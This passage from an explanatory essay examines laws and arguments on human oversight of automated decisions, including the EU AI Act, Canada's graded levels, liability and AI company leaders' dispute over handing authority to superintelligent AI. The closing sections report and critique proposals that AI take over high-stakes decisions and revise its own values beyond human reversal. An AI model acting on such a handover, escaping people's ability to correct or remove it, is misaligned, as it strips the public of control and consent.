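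The committee also recommended a dedicated AI law. Under its proposals, high-risk systems would need approval before use, organisations would have to disclose when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people, and a new regulator could take systems off the market (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The regulator would give a body outside the companies the authority to stop a system. The recommendations don't bind the government.

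### The EU AI Act and risk to the public

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems. Some of these systems make or support decisions about individuals, such as who gets a job, a loan or a welfare benefit. Others could endanger many people at once. Article 14 requires makers to design every high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

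The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The maker must build the necessary measures into the system or identify measures that the organisation using it can carry out. The European Commission's *Article 14* contains the full text as of July 2026, and the prescription system can illustrate its main clauses.

| Clause | What people must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
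| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that it can't see a pregnancy missing from the record |
| 4(b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a long run of correct renewals makes a bad one easier to approve |
| 4(c) | Interpret its output correctly | Know whether "low risk" refers to the drug or to the patient |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Cancel one patient's renewal |
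| 4(e) | Interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state | Suspend all renewals while doctors take over |
| 5 | Have two competent people separately confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it | Does not apply to prescriptions |

Article 14(4) of the AI Act provides for people to override the system in a particular case (point d) and to stop it while it runs (point e). Neither point requires a person to approve each decision, so a system can satisfy Article 14 with people on the loop. An employer whose hiring software rejects candidates by itself could therefore comply with Article 14 and still violate Article 22 of the GDPR.

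The clause on automation bias only requires makers to enable people to stay aware of the bias, but people can be aware of it and still be unable to resist it. The article also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The EDPS defines meaningful oversight more strictly, as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. An organisation could test for this improvement by checking whether its overseers' corrections are right more often than wrong, which is the human correction condition.

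Clause 4(d) covers the power to override the machine "in any particular situation". If engineers applied this literally to every protective system, it would be dangerous because operators could cancel an emergency shutdown halfway. The article requires these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", which should leave room for a shutdown that runs to completion. Clause 4(e) suits such systems better because it requires a halt in a safe state, although an electricity grid may have no safe state in which to halt.

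The check by two people applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a suspect's face out of a crowd. The second officer will probably catch fewer false matches than if the two officers' mistakes were independent, because people who look alike to one officer often look alike to another. Suppose each officer misses 30 percent of false matches. If their mistakes were independent, 9 percent would get past both, but if the second officer misses 70 percent of those the first missed, 21 percent get through. EU or national law can also waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate, including for uses where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty.

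The high-risk list covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A program that monitors water pressure to prevent a burst main would count, but one that only forecasts demand for the billing department would not. Under the Act, overseers of a hiring program must have much the same kinds of power as overseers of a water network. The Act doesn't require more human control as the number of people exposed to a fault rises, so it doesn't follow the two-part rule.

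Most of these duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the high-risk list, including critical infrastructure. For AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as lifts, they now start on 2 August 2028. A private company's system already in use when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The delay gives makers time to test whether people can oversee their systems, but also a reason to launch before the duties begin.

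### Canada's graded levels

Canada's federal government ties the human role more closely to the harm a decision could do. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, introduced in 2019, a department answers a questionnaire about each system that makes or supports administrative decisions, and the score places the system in one of four levels.

| Level | Expected impact | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
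| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system may decide alone |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | The system may decide alone |
| III | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A person must make the final decision |

The impacts include those on people's rights, health and economic interests, on communities and on ecosystems. Higher levels also bring stricter review by outside experts and approval by more senior officials.

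The directive is right to give weight to irreversible harm. But at levels III and IV, it contradicts the first half of the two-part rule. If a machine made half as many mistakes as officials in decisions with grave effects on individuals, the rule would favour the machine, while the directive would still require an official to decide.

The levels may also underestimate errors that a system repeats across many cases. Someone who judged Robodebt by one typical debt might have placed it at level II, because an agency can refund money, but the scheme made unlawful demands of hundreds of thousands of people. The government also deducts 15 percent from a system's score if the department takes enough precautions, such as consulting experts and testing its data. A system that would score 56 percent, just inside level III, would then fall to level II and no longer need a person to make the final decision.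 The deduction is reasonable if the precautions reduce the danger, but the questionnaire records only whether the department took them, not how well they worked.

### Tasks reserved for people

US states have often reserved particular tasks for people. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a doctor or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or reduce care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials personally. Texas bars the companies that review claims from using an automated system to make all or part of an adverse decision. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from making therapeutic decisions, though therapists may use it for administrative work.

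The insurance laws limit only refusals, so software may still approve a treatment. This makes sense if wrongly refusing care does more harm than paying for unnecessary care. If the software wrongly refused 500 patients and doctors restored treatment for 300 of them, the law would help those patients even if the doctors also approved 400 unnecessary treatments. However, the insurer would pay for those treatments and might raise premiums to cover the cost.

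A law that requires a doctor to decide doesn't guarantee that the doctor will examine the case. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Nobody could read a patient's file in that time, yet a licensed doctor would have signed every refusal. Cigna disputed the account.

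States have also written rules for public officials. Just Tech's *Co-opting or centering the human worker in the digital age* describes a 2025 Virginia law that requires "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions. A Kentucky law from the same year requires human review depending on the risk or the use. Just Tech treats both as the most minimal form of human-in-the-loop law. Virginia's wording would presumably cover the Dane County judge, who reached independent decisions, but it might also cover an official who only pressed "accept".

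Utah's licensing law also reserves some tasks for clinicians, but the state can waive it, as it did for the prescription pilots. Utah's arrangement comes closest of these to the first half of the two-part rule, because test results can change who decides without a new statute. But legislators debate a statute in public before it takes effect, while even Utah's medical board heard about the first waiver late.

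### Who takes the blame

A law that puts a person in charge of a machine may also make that person liable when the machine fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared such people to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it, because the nearest operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. In one of Elish's examples, early accounts of the Three Mile Island accident blamed the operators, although the control room's instruments had misled them about a valve.

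The law's response to the fatal Uber crash in Arizona partly fits this description. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been distracted. They also found that Uber had poor safety procedures and had not designed its software to expect pedestrians outside crossings. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She had some control, since she could have braked, but Uber also had ways to prevent the crash.

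*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) discusses "responsibility gaps", in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine did. A legislator might put a person in the loop to close such a gap, but if that person can't influence the outcome, the law would only make it possible to punish someone who isn't responsible.

Contracts can also move liability away from those who could prevent the harm. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Suppose a fault would cause $1 million of harm, and the developer could fix it for $100,000. A clinic that uses the system could catch only half of the bad decisions, by spending $400,000 on checks. If the contract makes the clinic liable, it will pay for the checks because they prevent $500,000 of harm, and the total cost, including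 the remaining harm, will be $900,000. If the developer is liable, it will fix the fault for $100,000 and there will be no further cost.

Liability might also push people to hand decisions to machines. US doctors commit malpractice when they injure a patient by giving care below the accepted standard, which usually depends on what other doctors do. Courts occasionally require more. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held two eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a simple glaucoma test, although few eye doctors routinely tested people that young.

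*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), by Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau, warns that once machines are demonstrably better at a diagnosis, courts will treat using them as the standard of care. A doctor who relies on unaided judgment and makes a mistake will then lose in court. At first, doctors and machines may do best together because they make different mistakes. As the machines improve, overruling them will become legally risky, and hospitals will have less reason to pay for a doctor's opinion. Eventually most diagnoses in medical records will come from machines. Developers will then train new systems on the output of old ones, and few doctors will be able to find the errors.

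Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau therefore proposed changing malpractice law so that the standard of care requires doctors to participate meaningfully. Their account of the legal pressure is convincing, and an experiment with mock jurors partly supports it. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer reported in 2021 that American adults judged a doctor more favourably for accepting an AI's advice to give standard treatment than for rejecting it. But this requirement would harm patients wherever doctors' corrections make the results worse. The danger to training data can also be partly avoided, because developers can train a system on biopsies or later cancers instead of earlier diagnoses. A narrower duty to have doctors diagnose a random sample of cases unaided would preserve some skill and independent evidence without adding a doctor to every decision.

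### Does human oversight legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, has argued that laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 such policies. Green argues that most people can't do what the policies expect of them, and experiments on oversight largely support this. Green also argues that a promise of human review makes a flawed or controversial system look acceptable, so an agency can adopt it without addressing whether it should. Officials can then blame frontline staff when the system fails.

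Robodebt is a good example of the second objection. The manual step that the department added in 2017 addressed complaints that a computer was acting alone, but it did not change the unlawful method.

Instead of assuming that oversight works, Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its overseers could do their job. The agency could adopt the algorithm only after public review and democratic approval. Under this rule, Robodebt's officials would have had to explain in public why averaging so rarely matched the debts that staff calculated by hand.

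In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list roles for people in the loop besides correcting errors, such as justifying a decision, taking responsibility for it, slowing the process down or dealing with the person affected. A welfare official who never catches a mistake might still help a claimant understand a refusal. But if a law requires human involvement to reduce errors, these other benefits don't show that it works. Crootof and colleagues also criticise legislators who add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses, as if the strengths of the two added together. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after the Fitts list, and want the law to regulate the person and machine as one system.

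Another reply is that institutions can make oversight work. Crick describes Johann Laux's argument that a reviewer's competence, information and incentives depend on the institution, so a law could require a good institution instead of merely a person. This argument is compatible with much of Green's proposal. Laux and Green differ mainly in how hopeful they are that oversight can work, and the child protection teams that used a risk score well provide some basis for that hope.

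The most practical objection to Green is that removing a weak safeguard may leave no safeguard at all. Even hurried reviewers might have stopped some of the false fraud accusations that Michigan's unemployment system generated automatically. Requiring approval in advance would also delay the benefits of good systems. Green's critique therefore applies most strongly to agencies that offer human review instead of evidence that their systems work, and less to agencies that offer both.

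### Financial regulators: who answers for the process

In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, questioned the value of a human in the loop. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports their warning that checking individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, and that banks should instead assign responsibility for the integrity of the entire process, as they did before using the technology.

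The FSB consulted on twelve "sound practices" the following month. They make boards and senior managers responsible for how a firm uses AI, including which decisions it must never fully automate. Human oversight has to be more than a formality, so the people who carry it out need enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Firms should also track and analyse when staff override the AI, and assess whether the overseers are effective. This goes further than Article 14, because a firm would have to examine what its overseers achieve.

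According to the law firm Freshfields, the FSB identifies six forms of oversight, ranging from human approval of every decision to arrangements in which people handle only exceptions or leave more to the machine. The FSB suggests human approval where accuracy matters more than speed, such as in health insurance claims. That advice assumes that a person makes the decisions more accurate, which a firm would have to test. For AI agents, the FSB considers it impractical for people to monitor every decision in real time as firms use more of them. It suggests that effective monitoring may sometimes need another AI, although that AI may share the first one's blind spots.

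British regulators can fine senior managers who do not take reasonable steps to prevent failures in their areas. When the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and in 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that the main supplier was ready. An employee checking one account at a time could not have prevented the failure, but someone with authority over the whole project could have delayed the move.

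This approach works only if the responsible executive has the information and power to prevent the harm. Otherwise the executive takes the blame for something they couldn't control. Fines also come too late to contain a fault that spreads in minutes. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) describes the central bank's interest in kill switches as a faster remedy. Knight Capital's losses show why a bank would need one even if every manager knew who was responsible.

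## Reasons for human authority that do not rest on accuracy

People sometimes take a task back from a machine that does it better. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that predicted which homes had lead water pipes. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) recounts that the city gave in to community pressure and returned to human judgment, which found bad pipes far less often. The Atlantic reported that crews found lead at about 70 percent of the homes they dug up in 2017 and 15 percent in 2018. At those rates, finding 1,000 lead pipes takes about 1,400 digs with the tool and 6,700 without it.

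Some residents wanted the city to check every home so that nobody had to rely on a probability. This was reasonable, but families with lead pipes waited longer for the city to find the pipes. Keeping people in charge for reasons other than accuracy often causes similar harm, so the reasons have to be good enough to justify the extra mistakes.

### Someone must answer for the decision

If an official wrongly cuts off a family's benefits, the family can demand an explanation, and a superior can discipline the official for carelessness. When a program decides, nobody can discipline it, and its designers, the agency that bought it and the clerk who entered the data can each blame the others.

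Adding a person doesn't by itself make anyone accountable, as Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* points out. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for AI to draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence. A human referee would review and sign each one, and the time per ruling would fall from three hours to five minutes. A referee who signs after five minutes is formally responsible for the ruling but can hardly have weighed the evidence. The department would also investigate whenever a referee disagreed with the draft, which might discourage disagreement.

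Santoro argues in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don’t?* that accountability should follow the chain of design decisions, because the people who chose the data and the goals had more influence over the result than whoever was on duty when it went wrong. This is a good way to decide who should lose their job, but it doesn't explain to an affected family what happened in their case, so the agency also needs records that let someone reconstruct it. Both requirements can be met without a person making every decision.

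### The right to be heard

Huq retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose application for federal housing assistance failed after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error emerged only when "one conscientious human being" looked into the result.

Taylor's case is partly about accuracy, since a better check would have cleared her. But she could have wanted a hearing even if the check had been right. Someone who may lose a home might want to explain why they fell behind on the rent, and to speak to a person who could make an exception. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) reject the argument that machines should take over because people decide badly, on the grounds that decisions about people involve "special emotional and moral considerations".

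Reasons for human authority that do not rest on accuracy are more persuasive for some decisions than for others. They are stronger when a judge sentences a teenager, because the judge may show mercy, than when a patient with kidney disease needs medication, because the patient mostly wants the right dose. Human authority also does not guarantee a hearing, since officials decide many applications from paper files without hearing anyone.

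Huq replies that people take part in machine decisions too, so the question is when they take part. A hearing could come after the machine's decision. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose an individual right, modelled on due process, to challenge AI decisions, in addition to rules for whole systems.

Suppose an agency makes a million decisions a year. Giving everyone a 20-minute hearing would take about 200 full-time officials. If only the 5 percent who object got a hearing, about 30 officials could give each of them a full hour. That hour with an official who has the power to change the decision is worth more to them than 20 minutes with one working through a queue.

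This arrangement is weak because many wronged people never object, as Robodebt showed. Those who do may be the ones with money and connections. Levesque (2024) calls it "analog privilege" when a select few get human attention while everyone else gets automation, and gives examples from legal services and the moderation of online posts. An agency could reduce this problem by helping people object and by reviewing a random sample of cases where nobody objected.

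### Is there a general right to a human decision?

Huq considered four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision and found that none justifies such a right.

| Ground | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| People decide more accurately across the population | Sometimes the machine does |
| The affected person can take part and receive reasons | A hearing can follow a machine's decision, and some human decisions involve no hearing |
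| The state should reason about each person individually | Officials also apply general rules, and may not know their own real reasons |
| Machine decisions may harm other people or society | The harm depends on the system, so it supports limits on some systems |

Huq would instead give people a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Machines would decide only where there are many similar cases and enough past data to learn from. Those areas include welfare, hiring, and predictions for bail and sentencing, but exclude many of the questions that trials now settle.

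Statistical calibration would not be enough to satisfy Huq's right. If 20 percent of defendants miss their court date, a score that gives every defendant a 20 percent risk is calibrated, but it is useless for identifying who is more likely to miss it. A score can also accurately predict the wrong outcome. A court enforcing the right would therefore have to ask how well the machine distinguishes higher-risk from lower-risk people, and whether its goal is lawful.

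Shany (2023) makes a case for a right to a human decision in international human rights law. Advocates of earlier human rights justified them with moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support, and Shany applies the same criteria to this right. This answers the complaint that the right is merely a reaction to new technology, but Shany grants that the criteria are mostly descriptive. A proposed right could meet them and still leave people worse off.

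In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the right in Article 22 of the GDPR has failed to achieve any of its aims, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and wants the law to protect people's agency by other means. One candidate is a right to contest decisions, which gives people much of what they want from a human decision without stopping an agency from using a better machine.

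### The complaint against a worse human decision

A person harmed by a human mistake also has a complaint if a better machine was available. In the prescription example, doctors get 100 renewals in 10,000 wrong and the system gets 50 wrong. If 20 patients are in both groups, switching to the system would spare 80 patients a mistake. If the state insists on doctors for the sake of human dignity, each of those 80 could object that they would have preferred the correct prescription.

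But 30 patients whom doctors would have treated correctly would be treated wrongly after the switch, and they could complain that the state took their doctor away. Each complaint is equally strong for the person making it, and more patients could make the first. The best reason for the switch is that nobody knows in advance which group they will be in, and the system halves the average patient's risk, although it may raise the risk for patients it serves badly.

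The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* reads Huq as suggesting that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. It adds that the public's preference for human decisions may eventually give way to demands for artificial intelligence. But a right to a better decision requires some agreement about what "better" means. We can compare a doctor and a system by how many strokes each prevents, but we have no similar measure of how much mercy a teenager deserves.

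### Which tasks people would hand over

Surveys suggest that people care about more than accuracy. In December 2022 the Pew Research Center asked about 11,000 American adults about AI in health care. Sixty percent said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on it for diagnosis and treatment. Yet more respondents expected it to reduce doctors' mistakes (40 percent) than to increase them (27 percent). Fifty-seven percent thought it would harm the relationship between patients and doctors.

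In a 2019 survey by Lubars and Tan, people did not, on average, prefer full automation for any of 100 tasks. The survey also asked why. Willingness to delegate a task correlated most strongly with trust in the machine's ability and in its respect for the person's interests. People were less willing to delegate tasks that they thought needed social skill or creativity. Willingness had no statistically significant relationship with the harm a failure would do or with whether people thought someone must be held accountable for mistakes.

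That fits poorly with the argument from answerability, at least as an account of what people want. It also fits poorly with the two-part rule, since people did not clearly want more human control when more was at stake. But the respondents were American online workers imagining tasks, and they disagreed widely, especially about cleaning the house and breaking up with a partner. Both surveys also predate today's AI systems, so they are poor evidence of what people would delegate now.

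### Consent by one person and by a population

An adult can agree to let a machine decide, much as she can agree to a risky operation. Her consent counts if she knows roughly how well the machine performs, could have chosen a person instead, and will bear most of the consequences herself. A patient who chooses automatic prescription renewal over a two-month wait for an appointment may have poor alternatives, but overruling her choice would not improve them.

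One user's consent doesn't cover anyone else. A pedestrian crossing in front of a driverless taxi had no say in the passenger's choice to ride in it. Even a million separate agreements don't amount to public consent. If a faulty dosing entry in a prescription system sends 3,000 patients to hospital in one week, a man injured in a car crash may find no free bed, although he never used the system. Errors that affect many users at once therefore weaken the case for leaving the choice to each user.

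Some decisions also trade one group's interests against another's. Suppose an ambulance service can run its dispatch software in two ways. One saves 50 lives a year in the city and 4 in the countryside; the other saves 45 and 8. Even if the service could predict these results perfectly, it would still have to decide whether saving four more rural lives is worth losing five urban ones. Santoro calls such trade-offs "policy choices that require democratic accountability".

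One objection is that voters have never approved most of the trade-offs officials make now. A majority can also consent to something unfair to a minority. In Santoro's example, dispatch software sends too many police patrols to minority neighbourhoods, and many voters elsewhere might not mind. Public consent therefore needs limits, such as laws against discrimination.

A published software setting chosen by elected representatives is easier to challenge than one that an engineer picked without telling anyone. This is a reason for public control over the software's aims, but not for letting a dispatcher override the software on individual calls. A dispatcher who redirects an ambulance has to take it from somewhere else, and so makes the same trade-off with less information and no mandate.

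### Powers that are hard to take back

A society may hand a power to a machine for good reasons and later be unable to take it back. The people who knew how to do the work may have retired, and other institutions may have come to depend on the machine. *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) describes a legal version of this problem. Judges can slowly change how they interpret a rule as society changes, but this becomes harder if programmers build today's interpretation into software.

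Crootof opens with reports that an Estonian team was designing an AI to settle claims of up to €7,000, with an appeal to a human judge. Estonia's justice ministry later denied developing a robot judge. If such a system had existed, the appeal would have given judges a chance to update the law, but only if enough people appealed and the developers then changed the software.

Human institutions are also slow to change, while engineers can sometimes correct software in a day. Waiting does irreversible harm too, because patients die of avoidable mistakes. For these reasons, an agency shouldn't refuse a better machine merely because it might be hard to remove. The agency can keep the power to go back by paying some staff to stay in practice, or by letting the machine's authority expire after three years unless legislators renew it. This is practical for prescriptions or small claims, but it would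 be much harder if the machine ran the government that had to take the power back.

### The dispute of November 2026

Leaders of the largest AI companies have quarreled publicly over whether people should ever hand over that much authority. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published in Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported a consensus among some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to people familiar with internal discussions, these employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, AI far more capable than people. Their reasoning extends the first half of the two-part rule. Proponents argue that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone, refusing to give it authority is irrational or even unethical.

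Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that where lives or safety are at stake, people will "really want to turn it over" to AI, though society will need time to adapt. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and compared the question to the old debate about autocracy, in which greater efficiency doesn't justify giving up self-determination (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He called handing over governance "a terrible idea" but described his view of AI completing tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, as "mixed"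 (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He said that giving AI more freedom in such tasks will often "save a lot of lives", though some uses may have to slow down or stop (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public statements, while Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's writing reasonably suggests that he supports a handover. The February remark fits the denial, because a life-critical case can be a single task. A passage in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* fits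 less well, because it describes one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps guided by human values.

The distinction between governing and completing a task is useful because it largely matches the distinction between public and individual consent. The boundary isn't sharp, though. Estimating the cost of a law, drafting it and dividing up a hospital budget are all tasks, but a government that delegated all of them would have little left to decide. It helps to ask whether the machine sets priorities among people who haven't agreed to it, and whether those people could take the power back. For example, an AI that distributes a country's income would be governing, even if its owners described this as a task.

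### Rival companies and the case for a handover

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had joined the argument three days before the Axios report, after an Anthropic employee announced a proof, made with Claude's help, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quotes Wang's post: "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". *'Handover of society' to AI is risky as superintelligence is arriving* (IANS, 2026) adds that Wang criticised colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem to solve.

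Wang also found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are. If that is right, a promise to stay in charge isn't enough, and companies would have to avoid building such a system or limit what it can do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea" in November and has moved towards limiting what such systems can do. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which he and Greg Brockman published on 30 November, proposes to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

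Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. The charge is fair against any company that hasn't both said what limit it would accept and stopped when it got there. It applies to Anthropic too, because Amodei also favours limits on AI that builds more powerful AI. Mowshowitz argues that the companies' leaders know a handover of control is unwanted but have no better plan, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

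In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, described what he calls the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will come to direct society. He said people share this view because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Such a prediction gives nobody the authority to act on it, and it may help make itself true if the people who could choose otherwise stop trying.

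Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that it is very important to give most high-stakes decisions to AI once it is aligned with good values, coherent and well tested. Under this proposal, the AI should be able to reflect on ethics and change its values as a result. This has some appeal, because people have held terrible moral views in the past and probably still hold some. But a test before the handover can only examine the values the AI has at that time, so the more those values can change, the less the test shows about how the AI would govern later.

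People must be able to reverse a decision to hand government to an AI. Suppose an AI government has a 90 percent chance of doing 10 units more good each year than a human one, and a 10 percent chance of doing 100 units less each year. Over 20 years, the expected gain is 180 units. If nobody can remove a bad AI government, the expected loss is 200 units, and people should refuse to let the AI govern. If they can remove it after one year, the expected loss is only 10 units. But a bad government would control the courts, the police and the elections that people would need to remove it.

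In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or where most of humanity would have agreed to one. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of people in the AI safety community support a handover, and says the general public strongly opposes it. The estimate is rough, but even unanimous support among specialists would not be consent from the billions of other people who would live under a handover.

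### The proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out Burnham's plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies next year. It would have four guardrails:

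- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Only the first guardrail directly concerns authority. Being able to notice a failure and step in is closer to stop authority than to a veto over each case, so this guardrail could allow a machine to decide alone in tasks where it does better than people. The statement doesn't specify who must be able to step in or how quickly.

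Burnham's principle applies "always", so it would bind later generations who might have good reasons to choose differently. But they could repeal a ban on handing over power, whereas they might be unable to undo a handover. This difference supports the principle for government, where mistakes may be permanent. It does little to justify human control of prescription renewals, which a clinic can quickly take back from a machine.

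Agreement will be difficult. Burnham called for global AI principles at the United Nations in September, hours after President Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Burnham wants elected governments to shape AI's future, but some G20 members, such as China and Saudi Arabia, don't hold competitive national elections. In those countries, a compact could keep people in control of AI without giving the public any say over what it does.
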